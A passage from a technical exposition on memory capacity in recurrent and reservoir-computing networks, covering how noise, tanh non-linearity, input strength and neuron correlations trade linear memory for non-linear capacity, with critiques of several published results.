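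This advantage depends on f being smooth at zero. Elu is less smooth there, so the lost share falls only with the square of the input's size instead of the fourth power. With relu, which has a corner at zero, halving the input halves both the signal and the remainder, so the lost share stays the same. Relu therefore falls between tanh, where smaller inputs reduce the lost share, and noise, where they increase it.

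The losses also build up differently along a chain. Independent noise adds variance in proportion to the number of steps. In a linear chain with a gain of one and a noise variance of 0.01, R² falls to 0.5 at delay 99 and 0.09 at delay 999, and eventually approaches zero. Tanh subtracts about x³/3 at each step, always with the same sign, so for weak inputs the variance of the distortion at first grows with the square of the number of steps. But the signal shrinks along the chain, which slows the distortion, and R² never falls below its limit of 0.64.

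### Repetition and better decoders

Given the same sequence of inputs, a noiseless non-linear network always ends in the same state, so the non-linear remainder is also the same each time. Averaging the final state over 100 presentations of one sequence would cut the variance of noise to a hundredth but leave the remainder unchanged.

A non-linear decoder can use the remainder, as the inverse of tanh does. In a linear network with normally distributed inputs and noise, however, the best linear readout is also the best decoder of any kind, so a non-linear decoder can't recover anything more. Fisher information would show no loss in a noiseless tanh chain. As the noise variance approaches zero, J(k) grows without limit at every delay the chain can hold, while the R² of the linear readout stays well below one.

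A readout can also lose accuracy in a linear network without noise, because the network keeps transforming what it stores. Lee trained a readout to recognise one of two stored signals in such a network. In one type of network, it was right 77 per cent of the time at the time step used for training, but at other time steps it did little better than guessing. The information was intact, and applying the known transformation to the readout restored its accuracy.

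### Coordinates and normality

Networks also rank differently under noise than under non-linearity, because the effect of a non-linearity depends on which signals share a neuron. Fisher memory can't depend on this, since rotating the coordinates leaves it unchanged.

The table illustrates this for the four networks of the previous section. It compares each network's Fisher memory with noise to the expected R² of a linear readout with tanh and no noise. Each network has 100 neurons and a gain of 1.01, starts at rest and receives 100 inputs. Lee's version of the theory gives the totals for the ring and the random orthogonal network, which have no stationary Fisher memory at this gain.

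| Network | J_tot, linear with noise | J for the oldest input | R² for the oldest input, tanh without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 6.3 | 0.023 | 0.68 |
| Rotated chain | 6.3 | 0.023 | below 0.01 |
| Ring | 1 | 0.023 | 0.68 |
| Random orthogonal | 1 | 0.023 | below 0.01 |

The total differs between the two normal networks and the two non-normal ones, while the tanh readout differs between the networks that keep inputs in different neurons and those that mix them. The information about the oldest input is the same in all four. Orhan and Pitkow compared only the chain and the random orthogonal network, which differ in both normality and mixing, so noise and non-linearity seemed to have similar effects.

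### When both are present

Real networks have both noise and non-linearities, and their effects do not simply add up. In a linear network, J(k) is the same for every input history. With tanh, it depends on the inputs, because the slope of tanh determines how much of a small change gets through.

After 100 applications of tanh at a gain of one, a small change to an input of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.46 of its original size, and a small change to an input of 2 shrinks to about 0.0001. If the only noise is in the measurement of the final state, that measurement gives more than ten million times as much information about a small change in the smaller input as about one in the larger. The non-linearity alone only makes the exact size of the larger input hard to read, but with even slight noise, no decoder can recover it.

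## Where the lost linear memory goes

Noise fills part of a network's state with signals unrelated to the input. Without noise, the state depends only on past inputs, so whatever replaces the lost linear memory must be a non-linear function of those inputs. Dambre and colleagues proved in 2012 that the capacities of a network of N neurons for reconstructing past inputs, together with their squares, cubes and products, add up to at most N, and to exactly N under mild conditions. Under those conditions, any loss of linear capacity is matched by an equal gain in non-linear capacity.

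### Capacity for any function of the inputs

The formula for linear decodability works for any target, not just a plain past input. Let z_t be some function of the input history, such as s_(t-1)² or s_(t-1) s_(t-3). The share of its variance that the best linear readout recovers is its capacity:

C(z) = Cov(z_t, h_t) Γ^(-1) Cov(h_t, z_t) / Var(z_t)

For z_t = s_(t-k), this is m(k).

Capacities only add up sensibly if the targets are uncorrelated. Suppose a neuron holds a standard normal input s. Its capacity for s is 1, but its capacity for s³ is 0.6, because s and s³ are correlated. Counting both would give a single neuron a total of 1.6. The remedy is to replace s³ with s³ − 3s, which is uncorrelated with s. For normally distributed inputs, the polynomials built in this way are the Hermite polynomials. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, they are the Legendre polynomials:

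P_1(s) = s, P_2(s) = (3s² − 1)/2, P_3(s) = (5s³ − 3s)/2

Functions of several inputs are products of such polynomials, for example P_1(s_(t-1)) P_2(s_(t-4)). Any two different products are uncorrelated because the inputs are independent, and dividing each by its standard deviation makes the set orthonormal. The degree of a product is the sum of the degrees of its factors, so the example has degree 3. The functions of degree one are the past inputs themselves, so their capacities add up to the memory capacity.

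The theorem limits the total capacity of any orthonormal set of functions to at most N. The total is exactly N if the set is complete, the network has fading memory, and its neurons' activities are linearly independent. A set is complete if combinations of its members can approximate every finite-variance function of the inputs. Fading memory means that a long enough run of recent inputs determines the network's state to any desired precision, whatever came before. Linear independence means that no neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the others' activities.

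The proof extends the one for the linear bound, which replaced the neurons with N uncorrelated coordinates of variance one and treated the past inputs as perpendicular axes. Orthonormal functions of the inputs are also perpendicular axes, so each coordinate still contributes at most one to the total. If the network has fading memory, each coordinate is a function of the inputs. A complete set of orthonormal functions can represent any such function, so each coordinate then contributes exactly one.

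*Innovation Capacity of Dynamical Learning Systems* (Polloreno, 2026) gives a short version of this argument. The total is the dimension of the space of signals that a linear readout can produce, which is the rank of Γ.

In a relu chain with standard normal inputs, each neuron holds max(0, s) for one past input s. Its capacity is 0.73 for s and 0.23 for s² − 1, and the remaining 0.03 or so is for polynomials of degree 4, 6 and so on. A chain of 100 neurons therefore has a capacity of 73 for the inputs themselves, 23 for their squares and about 3 for higher even-degree polynomials.

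Each neuron in the chain contains at most one input, so distortion alone produces only functions of single inputs, while interference produces products of different inputs. The random orthogonal tanh network in the earlier comparison had an estimated memory capacity of about 45 out of 100. If it meets the two conditions, the other 55 or so must belong to higher-degree functions, mostly such products.

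### How a cubic term supplies a product

Suppose two neurons receive (s_2 − s_1)/√2 and (s_2 + s_1)/√2, as in the rotating network but without the earlier application of f to s_1. Let f(x) = x − x³/3, and let both inputs be spread evenly between −1 and 1. Subtracting the first neuron's activity from the second's and dividing by √2 gives

s_1 − s_1³/6 − s_1 s_2²/2

Rewriting the powers in terms of Legendre polynomials turns this into

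0.73 s_1 − 0.07 P_3(s_1) − 0.33 s_1 P_2(s_2)

The three terms are uncorrelated and account for 95.7, 0.3 and 4.0 per cent of the variance. These percentages are also the capacities for the three functions. The sum of the two activities gives the same expression with s_1 and s_2 swapped, so the linear memory falls from 2 to 1.91 and the other 0.09 becomes capacity for cubes and products.

An R² of 0.04 is of little use to anyone who needs the product s_1 P_2(s_2). Extra neurons help here too. Add two neurons that receive half as much input, as in the four-neuron network that cancelled interference. The combination 8f(x/2) − f(x) = 3x isolated the linear part. A different combination isolates the cube:

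2f(x/2) − f(x) = x³/4

The readout now has access to both the linear parts and the cubes.

| Function | Capacity with two neurons | Capacity with four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| s_1 and s_2, each | 0.957 | 1 |
| s_1 P_2(s_2) and s_2 P_2(s_1), each | 0.040 | 0.92 |
| P_3(s_1) and P_3(s_2), each | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Total | 2 | 4 |

Doubling the number of neurons from two to four raised the capacity for each product more than twentyfold. With four neurons, the readout can subtract the large linear terms, which mask the small cubic ones when there are only two neurons.

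Halving the inputs cuts the non-linear capacity of the two-neuron network from 0.086 to 0.003. The four-neuron network keeps its non-linear capacity of exactly 2, but its cubic signal shrinks to an eighth of its size, so the readout needs correspondingly larger weights to recover it.

### Measuring the split

Dambre and colleagues tested the theorem on a tanh network of 50 neurons, run for a million steps with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and measured polynomials up to degree 9. As they increased the input weights, capacity moved from plain inputs to polynomials of higher degree. Practically none went to even degrees, because tanh is an odd function. Reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of the whole state, but a product of even degree keeps its sign, so it can't correlate with the state.

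Goudarzi and colleagues asked how much of this behaviour depends on the exact shape of tanh. They replaced it with truncations of its Taylor series: x, x − x³/3, x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 and so on. To measure linear memory, they used a ring of 50 neurons with a gain of 0.9, inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, and input weights of +v or −v. With v below 0.05, the tanh ring had the same memory capacity as the linear one. Above 0.05, its capacity was lower. Using x − x³/3 lowered capacity as much as the full tanh did, and adding further terms made no difference.

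They measured cubic capacity separately, by summing the capacities for P_3 of single past inputs. The ring couldn't do this task, so they used a random symmetric network with a gain of 0.1. The cubic function x − x³/3 again matched tanh. They call this a "quadratic approximation" in their abstract, but the function has no quadratic term. It was also enough to predict the Mackey–Glass series, a standard chaotic benchmark, but the results on a NARMA task varied too much between runs to be conclusive.

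This agreement is limited evidence. Goudarzi and colleagues scaled the inputs to keep every neuron's activity below 1 in magnitude, where a short Taylor series fits tanh well. The cubic test also left out products of different inputs, and its total stayed below 5. Because the test used a different network, we can't use it to determine what replaced the linear memory lost in the ring.

The cubic capacity exceeded that of the linear network once v passed 0.001. At that value the term x³/3 is only a few times 10^(−10), so the threshold probably reflects the precision of the pseudo-inverse used to fit the readout more than any property of tanh. Without noise, even a non-linear signal this small can count in full toward the capacity.

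Abdalla and Rontani (2026), in *Organization of computation in reservoir computing*, measured how small these signals usually are. They generated 10,000 random tanh networks of 50 neurons with varied gains, input weights and sparsity, and split each network's state into perpendicular directions ordered by strength. They then compared each degree's share of the measured capacity with its share of the state's energy (the sum of the squared activities). Each neuron received a constant bias, which breaks the symmetry of tanh and so allows even degrees.

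| Degree | Share of measured capacity | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 36% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 35% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07% |

Without the bias, plain inputs accounted for 21 per cent of the capacity and cubic functions for 68 per cent, but plain inputs still accounted for 99.9 per cent of the energy. The activity of these networks is therefore almost entirely a weighted sum of past inputs, even though most of their capacity is non-linear.

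Linear memory is lost partly because a random linear network holds its oldest inputs at exponentially small strength, so even a slight non-linearity produces cubes and products of inputs that outweigh them. The capacity that the theorem assigns to non-linear functions may therefore be as hard to use as the linear capacity it replaces. Abdalla and Rontani warn that experimental noise can easily swamp it. They also found that stronger inputs move the higher-degree functions into stronger directions, which should make these functions easier to read.

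### Reading more neurons

An observer often reads only some of a network's neurons, particularly when the network is a physical device and each connection costs money. If the observer reads L neurons, the theorem's limit is L in place of N. Takasu and Aoyagi (2025), in *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity*, studied how the linear and non-linear parts grow with L. Their model is

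x_i(t) = Σ_j J_ij f(x_j(t−1)) + u_i s_t + ξ_i(t)

Here x_i is the total input to neuron i, and the readout is a weighted sum of the x_i before f is applied. The recurrent weights J_ij are independent normal draws with variance g²/N, where g is the gain, and the input weights u_i have variance one. The input s_t is normally distributed with variance σ_s². Each neuron also receives its own noise ξ_i with variance σ_n².

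In simulations of 1,000 tanh neurons with σ_n = 0.1, memory capacity rose with L, but each extra neuron added less than the one before. The theories of Haruna and Nakajima and of Schuecker and colleagues can't reproduce this, because ignoring correlations between neurons makes memory exactly proportional to L.

Takasu and Aoyagi put the correlations back. They split the covariance matrix of the L neurons into its diagonal D and the rest, E. They let L grow as √N, while σ_s² shrinks as 1/√N and the noise stays fixed. The entries of E are then of order 1/√N, small enough to expand the inverse as a series:

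(D + E)^(-1) = D^(-1) − D^(-1) E D^(-1) + D^(-1) E D^(-1) E D^(-1) − …

The first term treats the neurons as uncorrelated, and the later ones correct for overlap. To average each term over random networks, they used the cavity method from statistical physics. This adds a few extra neurons whose weights are independent of the existing activity. The extra neurons are easy to analyse and behave statistically like all the others. For each term, the average at delay k turns out to be a fixed multiple of the average at delay k − 1. The result is

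m(k) = q_k − q_k² + q_k³ − …

with

q_k = L (σ_s²/K) (gc)^(2k)

Here K is the variance of a neuron's total input and c is the average slope of f. The factor multiplying L is the decodability from a single neuron, so q_k is the decodability L neurons would give if each contributed separately.

The series adds up to q_k/(1 + q_k), which grows more slowly as q_k increases. Suppose a single neuron recovers 1 per cent of the variance of the newest input, and 80 per cent as much for each further step back. Ten neurons then have a memory capacity of 0.47, and fifty have 1.99, which is 4.2 times as much for five times the neurons. With fifty neurons, the newest input has a decodability of 0.33. Since decodability can never exceed one, each new neuron adds less and less to it, while the decodability of older inputs still grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons.

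The predictions agreed with simulations of 10,000 neurons up to a certain L, beyond which the series diverges. This is a limitation of the expansion, since the closed form q_k/(1 + q_k) stays finite for every L.

To measure the slowdown, Takasu and Aoyagi divided the memory capacity by L times the capacity of a single neuron. This ratio is one if memory is proportional to L. In the example it is 0.80 for fifty neurons. The ratio fell faster as L grew when inputs were stronger, the gain was smaller or noise was weaker, all of which make neurons more correlated. They also drew 100 random settings outside the range of the theory and found that the ratio fell to one half at a smaller L when the average correlation between neurons was stronger.

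Correlations between neurons slow the growth of memory only when the state also contains noise or a non-linear remainder. Takasu and Aoyagi conclude that correlations shape this growth, but they also point out that neurons in a noiseless linear network are strongly correlated and its memory capacity is still exactly L. The formula q_k/(1 + q_k) has the same form as the decodability J/(1 + J) of a signal in independent noise. Each neuron holds another faint copy of the same inputs against its own background, and more copies add little once the signal is readable.

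### Higher degrees appear in turn

In a noiseless network with fading memory, total capacity must still grow by one with each linearly independent neuron, so non-linear capacity must increase as the growth of linear memory slows. Takasu and Aoyagi confirmed this for 1,000 tanh neurons with a gain of 0.9, σ_s = 0.3 and no noise. The capacities up to degree 9 added up to almost exactly L. As linear memory grew more slowly, cubic capacity began to rise, followed by degree 5 and then higher odd degrees. Each of these non-linear capacities grew faster than linearly with L. Takasu and Aoyagi found the same order in a noisy network, in a chaotic one and in networks with relu.

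They couldn't derive this pattern mathematically, but they proved that without correlations between neurons, the capacity for every degree would be proportional to L from the start, so correlations must play some part. The four-neuron example suggests that they matter because a readout can recover a weak cubic signal only after it has enough neurons to cancel the stronger linear signals that mask it. Abdalla and Rontani's measurements are consistent with this, since higher degrees tended to occupy weaker directions. Reading more neurons therefore gives diminishing returns for recovering the past inputs themselves, but tasks that require products of those inputs may need many neurons.

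### When the total falls short

With noise, a loss of linear memory need not be matched by a gain in non-linear capacity, because the state no longer depends on the inputs alone. Polloreno proves that the capacity for functions of the inputs and the capacity for functions that involve the noise still add up to the rank of Γ. The second capacity doesn't help recover inputs, because the noise is unknown. A noisy linear network loses memory without gaining any non-linear capacity, because it can't compute squares or products.

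A non-linear network also multiplies noise with the inputs, and these products take up further capacity. Consistent with this, Dambre and colleagues found that, at the same signal-to-noise ratio, a tanh network lost a larger share of its total capacity when they made it more non-linear by strengthening its input.

Chaos has a similar effect. In a chaotic network, tiny differences in the starting state grow, so the inputs alone don't determine the state and the network lacks fading memory. With a gain of 2.5 and σ_s = 2, Takasu and Aoyagi measured capacities that added up to far less than L, even without noise.

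The limit is lower when neurons are dependent. In the identity network, all neurons hold the same number, so its total memory over all functions of the inputs is one, even if f is tanh. Its linear memory is therefore one minus whatever share goes to nonlinear functions such as cubes and products.

The measured total capacity can also fall short when the true total does not, because the measurement leaves out some functions of the inputs. In *Techniques for Enhancing Memory Capacity of Reservoir Computing*, Yokota, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) fed a tanh network of 200 neurons through a delay line. Capacity for low degrees rose, but capacity for high degrees and the measured total both fell. The theorem's limit stayed the same because the number of neurons read out had not changed. However, they measured only polynomials of single inputs, up to 15 steps back, which leaves out every product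 of different inputs.

Including the products makes the total capacity easy to overestimate, because there are so many of them. With 50 delays there are 22,100 polynomials of degree 3. With 50 neurons and a run of 10,000 steps, finite data inflates the capacity for each polynomial by about 0.005. Together these errors would add about 110 to a total that can't exceed 50. Dambre and colleagues therefore set every capacity below a small threshold to zero, and Takasu and Aoyagi chose their threshold so that a capacity whose true value is zero would exceed it only once in 10,000 cases.

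The threshold also removes real capacity when a network has only a little for each of many functions, as strongly driven networks do. Dambre and colleagues gave this as one reason that, with strong input, their measured totals began to fall at lower gains. The review *Quantum Reservoir Computing* (2026) recommends reporting capacities only with the input distribution, set of functions, run length and estimation method, since the measured values depend on all of them.

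## Does any non-linearity harm memory?

Linear and non-linear capacity together cannot exceed N, so a network that computes more products of its inputs has less capacity left to recall the inputs themselves. Even so, a non-linear network can recall a chosen past input better than any linear network of the same size, and when neurons are noisy and have a limited range, saturation can make memory last longer. *Reservoir Computing Beyond Memory-Nonlinearity Trade-off* (Inubushi and Yoshimura, 2017) is therefore wrong to claim that any non-linearity degrades memory, whatever the decoder, though its argument does show how later inputs can obscure a small change in an earlier one.

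The claim goes back to a question Jaeger left open: "Are linear networks always optimal for large MC?", where MC is memory capacity. Inubushi and Yoshimura call a positive answer the Jaeger conjecture. Jaeger's tutorial reports, as a general empirical observation, that more non-linear networks have lower memory capacity. In its example, a simulated random network of 400 neurons lost capacity when tanh neurons replaced the linear ones and the weights stayed the same.

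### The argument from small changes

Take a single neuron with the update h_t = f(w h_(t-1) + s_t), and run it twice. The inputs are the same in both runs except for one old input, which differs by a tiny amount. Just after that input enters, the two states differ by δ_0. Each later step multiplies the difference by w and by the slope of f at the neuron's total input, so after n steps it is

δ_n = w^n f'(a_1) f'(a_2) … f'(a_n) δ_0

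where a_j is the total input at the j-th later step. Inubushi and Yoshimura define memory as the ability to reconstruct δ_0 from δ_n.

In a linear network every slope is one, so the difference after n steps is w^n δ_0, and dividing by w^n gives δ_0 exactly. With tanh, the slopes depend on the inputs that arrived in between. Suppose w = 1 and the difference after one step is 0.00042. The original difference could have been 0.00042 if the total input was near zero, where the slope is 1, or 0.001 if the total input was 1, where the slope is 0.42. Since the product of slopes is unrelated to δ_0, Inubushi and Yoshimura treat it as a kind of noise that multiplies the signal.

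The last step uses mutual information, the average amount that observing one quantity reveals about another. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The non-linear network's δ_n is the linear network's δ_n multiplied by a factor that carries no information about δ_0, so it reveals no more about δ_0 than the linear network's δ_n does. This reasoning does not depend on the shape of f or on a linear readout, so the paper concludes that non-linearity "always" degrades memory.

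### An unequal comparison

The inequality is correct for infinitesimal changes, but it proves little. In the noiseless linear network, δ_n determines δ_0 to unlimited precision, so no network could do better. The inequality also allows the non-linear network to do equally well.

A tanh chain does that. No later input reaches the neuron that holds the old one, so the product of slopes depends only on the old input's own size. Inubushi and Yoshimura calculate the information separately for each starting state, which fixes that size and makes the product a constant. By their measure, the tanh chain has lost nothing, but distortion reduces its capacity for a linear readout to about 75 out of 100 with standard normal inputs. Their argument therefore covers interference but not distortion.

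Even for interference, the loss depends on what the observer knows. δ_n is the difference between two runs, and a readout has access to only one. To calculate δ_n, an observer must know what the state would have been without the change. For tanh, that state also determines the most recent slope, which equals one minus the square of the neuron's activity. In the example, a total input of 1 gives an activity of 0.76, so the slope is 1 − 0.76², or 0.42. Dividing 0.00042 by 0.42 gives the original 0.001.

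An observer who also knows the later inputs can undo the earlier steps. The observer applies the inverse of tanh to the activity, subtracts the latest input and divides by w to get the previous activity, which gives the previous slope. Repeating this recovers the whole product, and dividing by it gives δ_0, as in the linear case.

These later inputs cancel in the linear network when one run is subtracted from the other, but in the non-linear network they remain in the slopes and count as noise. The comparison therefore overstates the linear network's memory. By the measure of Inubushi and Yoshimura, a single linear neuron with a non-zero weight remembers every past input perfectly, although its memory capacity is 1. Fisher memory has a similar problem, because it also treats the other inputs as known.

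The conclusion also does not hold for every decoder, because one that inverts tanh still recovers the stored inputs exactly from a noiseless tanh chain and from the two-neuron rotating network.

### A neuron that recalls the previous input

A network's response to small changes is also a poor guide to whether it can distinguish inputs that are far apart. A single neuron with a specially chosen f shows how large the discrepancy can be. Each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the neuron's activity should equal the previous input plus a tenth of the newest one. The neuron feeds back to itself with weight 1 and receives each new input with weight 0.01, so its total input has a different value for each combination of the last three inputs. This lets f map each value to the activity required next.

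| Last three inputs, oldest first | Total input | Output of f |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 1.09 | 0.9 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 0.91 | −0.9 |
| +1, −1, −1 | 0.89 | −1.1 |

Reversing all three signs reverses the sign of the output. Between these values, f is a step function that is flat around each total, so it removes small errors each time it is applied.

The activity has a variance of 1.01, of which the previous input contributes 1. A linear readout therefore recovers the previous input with an R² of 0.99. A linear neuron reaches at most 0.25 at this delay, since its decodability is w²(1 − w²). Adding more digits and stairs makes older inputs decodable. The input from five steps ago can be recovered from one such neuron with an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.07 for the best linear neuron.

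The function is contrived and works only because the inputs take two values, but it improves linear decodability at a chosen delay, which is enough to disprove the claim that every non-linearity harms memory. By Inubushi and Yoshimura's measure, this neuron has no memory, because the slope of f is zero on every stair and a small change vanishes at once. Its total capacity is still exactly 1. The R² for the newest input is only 0.01, so the capacity has shifted from the present input to past ones. This can't happen in a linear network, which never recalls a longer delay better than a shorter one.

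### Fixed weights and missing noise

The argument compares two networks with the same weights. Using the same weights is harmless without noise, because rescaling δ_n by a known constant doesn't change the information it carries. With measurement noise, a larger trace is easier to read, so the size of the slopes matters.

Tanh has slopes of at most one, so it can only shrink a trace relative to a linear neuron with the same weight. Other non-linearities enlarge the trace, such as sinh, which is one-to-one and has a slope of at least one everywhere. In a chain with weights of one, two applications of sinh to an input of 1 enlarge a small change by a factor of 2.7. If only the measurement is noisy, the Fisher information about that change is 7.5 times that in the linear chain. A linear chain with larger weights could match this, so the advantage comes from the amplification rather than the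 curvature. Likewise, the disadvantage of tanh comes from its shrinking of the trace.

A fairer comparison lets each network use the weights that suit it. A saturating network can use recurrent weights that would make a linear network unstable. Schuecker and colleagues found that their random tanh network, driven by fluctuating input, had the highest memory capacity at a gain above one, in a non-chaotic regime where small differences in its state can grow for a while but eventually die out.

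In their own simulations, Inubushi and Yoshimura trained readouts of random networks with 100 neurons to produce sin(ν s_(t-τ)) from inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. A larger ν makes the target more non-linear, and a larger τ requires longer memory. They adjusted the weights for each task, choosing the best gain between 0.1 and 3 and the best input strength between 0.2 and 6. Tanh networks did better when the target was more strongly non-linear and τ was below about 4, while linear networks did better when the target was nearly linear and τ was larger. They therefore proposed networks that combine both kinds of neuron.

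These results support a trade-off for tanh in random networks, but the differences can be very small. At ν = 1, the target is so close to a straight line that a linear readout with perfect memory would miss only 0.2 per cent of its variance. Inubushi and Yoshimura note that the tanh network approaches the linear network as the input strength approaches zero. Any advantage of linear neurons at long delays must therefore shrink when the inputs are weak enough. Inubushi and Yoshimura also report that the range of parameters they searched made little difference to their main results.

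Noise also removes the perfect record on which their inequality relies. Haruna and Nakajima (2026), in *Memory Uncertainty Relation and Harmonic Memory in Random Recurrent Networks*, give the decodability for large linear random orthogonal networks as

m(k) = α^k / (α^k + β/(1 − α))

where α is the squared gain and β the variance of the noise that each neuron receives at every step. The formula agreed well with their simulations of 1,600 neurons. For α = 0.9 and β = 0.01, adding up m(k) gives a capacity of about 23. A linear network can thus fall far short of N, which leaves room for a non-linear one to do better.

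### How saturation can correct errors

Toyoizumi's layered chain can use that room. It has L layers of n neurons each, so N = nL. Each neuron averages the activity of the layer before it, adds noise with standard deviation σ, and applies a saturating function f such as tanh(2x). At each time step, the first layer receives a new input of fixed size, either positive or negative. Inputs then advance one layer per step and never mix. To read an input that has reached the last layer, the decoder averages that layer's activity and takes the sign of the result.

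The network preserves the sign in two ways. Averaging over n neurons reduces the variance of the noise in a layer's mean activity to the order of 1/n. Saturation then reduces the remaining noise by pulling the mean activity back towards the nearer of two stable values, about 0.9 and −0.9 for tanh(2x) and σ = 0.3.

The network loses an input only when an unusually large fluctuation pushes a layer's mean past zero, towards the opposite stable value. The probability of this falls exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. Leaving out constants, Toyoizumi puts it at e^(−n) per layer. The probability that an input gets through all N/n layers is then about

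exp(−(N/n) e^(−n))

With a fixed n, noise has more chances to flip the sign as the chain gets longer, and the probability falls to zero. The probability stays high if n grows in proportion to log N, with a large enough factor. The network then has on the order of N/log N layers and holds an input for that many steps.

Toyoizumi checked this with neurons that output only +1 or −1, requiring the decoder to get the sign right 90 per cent of the time. For inputs of +1 and −1, that corresponds to an R² of 0.64. The longest usable chain closely followed 1.1 N/log N for σ = 0.4 and 0.25 N/log N for σ = 0.6, or about 1,200 and 270 steps with 10,000 neurons.

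The √N limit for neurons in their linear range doesn't contradict this result, because such neurons cannot remove noise. If the gain is exactly one, each layer adds σ²/n to the variance of the mean activity. Over L layers of n = N/L neurons each, this adds up to Lσ²/n = L²σ²/N. The noise therefore exceeds a signal of standard deviation σ_0 once L is greater than (σ_0/σ)√N. For 10,000 neurons, σ_0 = 1 and σ = 0.4, this happens after 250 steps.

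Noise also lowers the average slope of tanh, which makes it harder to tune the gain to one, as the linear range requires. With σ = 0.2, the average slope at zero signal is about 0.96, so Toyoizumi had to steepen f just enough to compensate.

The pull towards the stable values corrects errors, but it also erases differences in the size of the input. Storing k bits per time step therefore requires k parallel chains, each with its own binary input, and shortens the memory to the order of (N/k)/log(N/k) steps.

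Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the noise and the size of the network. Toyoizumi fed normally distributed inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5 to chains with the same numbers of neurons and layers, and measured how much information about the input reached the last layer. With tanh neurons and σ = 0.1, chains tuned to the linear range did better up to about 500 neurons, partly because they could carry more than one bit. Larger networks did better with a steep f, and at σ = 0.2 the steep f did better at every size tested. When f was exactly linear up to a hard limit and σ was 0.1, the linear range did better at every size tested.

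The mechanism also works in a simulation of 4,000 spiking neurons arranged in ten parallel chains. Most spike patterns reached the last of the 20 layers about 100 milliseconds after they entered, although a single neuron's membrane has a time constant of only 10 milliseconds. But saturation alone isn't enough for a long memory. Toyoizumi notes that randomly connected non-linear neurons had achieved memories of only order log N steps.

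Inubushi and Yoshimura cite the N/log N result as the best for non-linear networks and as evidence that non-linearity reduces memory, since linear networks can reach order N. But noisy linear networks reach order N only by amplifying their signals far beyond the range of any real neuron. Large networks of neurons that must saturate can remember an input's sign for longer by using the saturation than by avoiding it.

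### What remains of Jaeger's conjecture

A narrower statement does hold for independent inputs and a linear readout. No network of N neurons has a memory capacity above N, and generic linear networks without noise reach N. Jaeger had already proved both parts, so the open question has a positive answer for total capacity without noise, and no argument about small changes is needed.

A non-linear network can attain the same maximum capacity as a linear one. If every input is +1 or −1, a tanh chain has a capacity of exactly N, because tanh only rescales such inputs.

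Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, prove that random networks can attain N too. Their f is exactly linear between −d and d and saturates further out, and the inputs are +σ or −σ. If c is the largest input weight and ‖W‖ < 1 is the most that W can stretch any vector, the capacity is N with probability one whenever

σ < d(1 − ‖W‖) / (c√N)

For 100 neurons with d = 0.1, ‖W‖ = 0.9 and c = 1, inputs of size 0.001 are at the edge of this range. With inputs this small, the network stays in the linear part of f, so the theorem shows that a non-linearity doesn't harm memory as long as the inputs don't push the neurons into the non-linear part.

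Measurements on a physical device with four outputs fit the same limit. *Matching of signal, noise and hardware timescales for filtering and forecasting* (2026) reports that capacity was close to 4 when the measured non-linearity was low and declined as non-linearity rose. Both measures changed with the length of the data window used to calculate them. Short windows can inflate capacity through chance correlations, so non-linearity may not be the only cause of the decline.

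The limit of N does not apply when inputs are correlated. For that case, Gonon and colleagues prove a higher limit of N(1 + 2Σ|ρ_j|), where ρ_j is the correlation between inputs j steps apart and the sum starts at j = 1. If the correlation halves with every step, the limit is 3N. This limit is the same for linear and non-linear networks, and a network may not reach it, so it does not show which kind has more memory.

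## How input strength and recurrent gain set the loss

The same non-linear network can have a memory capacity of N or only 1, depending on how strong its inputs are. Ballarin and colleagues proved this in 2025 for a large class of random networks and concluded that memory capacity has "no practical value". Weak inputs keep the neurons where f is almost linear, while strong inputs push them onto its flat parts. The recurrent gain also matters, because a random network with a high gain produces its own activity, which can hide the input.

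### From N to 1 by changing only the input

The previous section gave the half of the theorem about weak inputs. These keep every neuron between −d and d, where f is exactly linear, so the network reaches full capacity. The half about strong inputs also requires f to equal exactly −1 below −D and +1 above D. As before, each input is +σ or −σ, and ‖W‖ is below one.

The proof for weak inputs starts from the linear network with the same weights. If c is the largest input weight, v has a length of at most c√N, and each later step multiplies the length of an input's trace by at most ‖W‖. Adding up the traces of all past inputs shows that the state's length is at most

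σc√N (1 + ‖W‖ + ‖W‖² + …) = σc√N / (1 − ‖W‖)

If this is below d, every neuron stays in the linear range, where f has no effect. The linear network's state then also satisfies the non-linear network's equation. The echo state property allows only one solution, so the two networks behave identically and have the same capacity.

For strong inputs, the proof compares the newest input with everything the network feeds back. Every activity lies between −1 and 1, so the state has a length of at most √N, and the recurrent connections contribute at most ‖W‖√N to any neuron. If b is the smallest input weight in absolute value, the newest input contributes at least σb. When

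σ > (‖W‖√N + D) / b

the newest input decides the sign of every neuron's total input and pushes it beyond D. Each neuron then outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the newest input and of its own input weight. The whole state has only two possible values. A readout recovers the newest input perfectly and every older input not at all, so the capacity is 1.

The earlier example, with 100 neurons and ‖W‖ = 0.9, has full capacity for σ below 0.001. If D = 3 and all input weights have size 1, its capacity is 1 for σ above 12. Both limits are conservative. In simulations, Ballarin and colleagues found that the first limit still worked without the factor √N, which would raise it to 0.01 here.

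Ballarin and colleagues point out that a computer's finite precision makes tanh behave as if it were exactly linear for very small inputs and exactly flat for large ones, although mathematically it is neither anywhere. In double precision, for positive x, tanh(x) rounds to x when x is below about 10^(−8) and to 1 when x is above about 19.

The theorem covers only the two extremes of input strength. To study the values in between, Ballarin and colleagues simulated networks of 30 neurons with ‖W‖ = 0.95, normally distributed input weights, and orthogonal, sparse or ordinary Gaussian recurrent matrices. With weak inputs, capacity came close to its maximum of 30 for some matrix types. As the inputs grew stronger, it eventually dropped to 1 for all of them. The shortfall in the other types under weak inputs doesn't contradict the theorem, because the numerical errors that affect simulated linear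 networks also occur here.

### Two conditions behind the lower limit

Interference causes the entire drop from N to 1, because the newest input overrides the older ones. Distortion does not contribute, since a linear readout can undo whatever f does to a single two-valued input.

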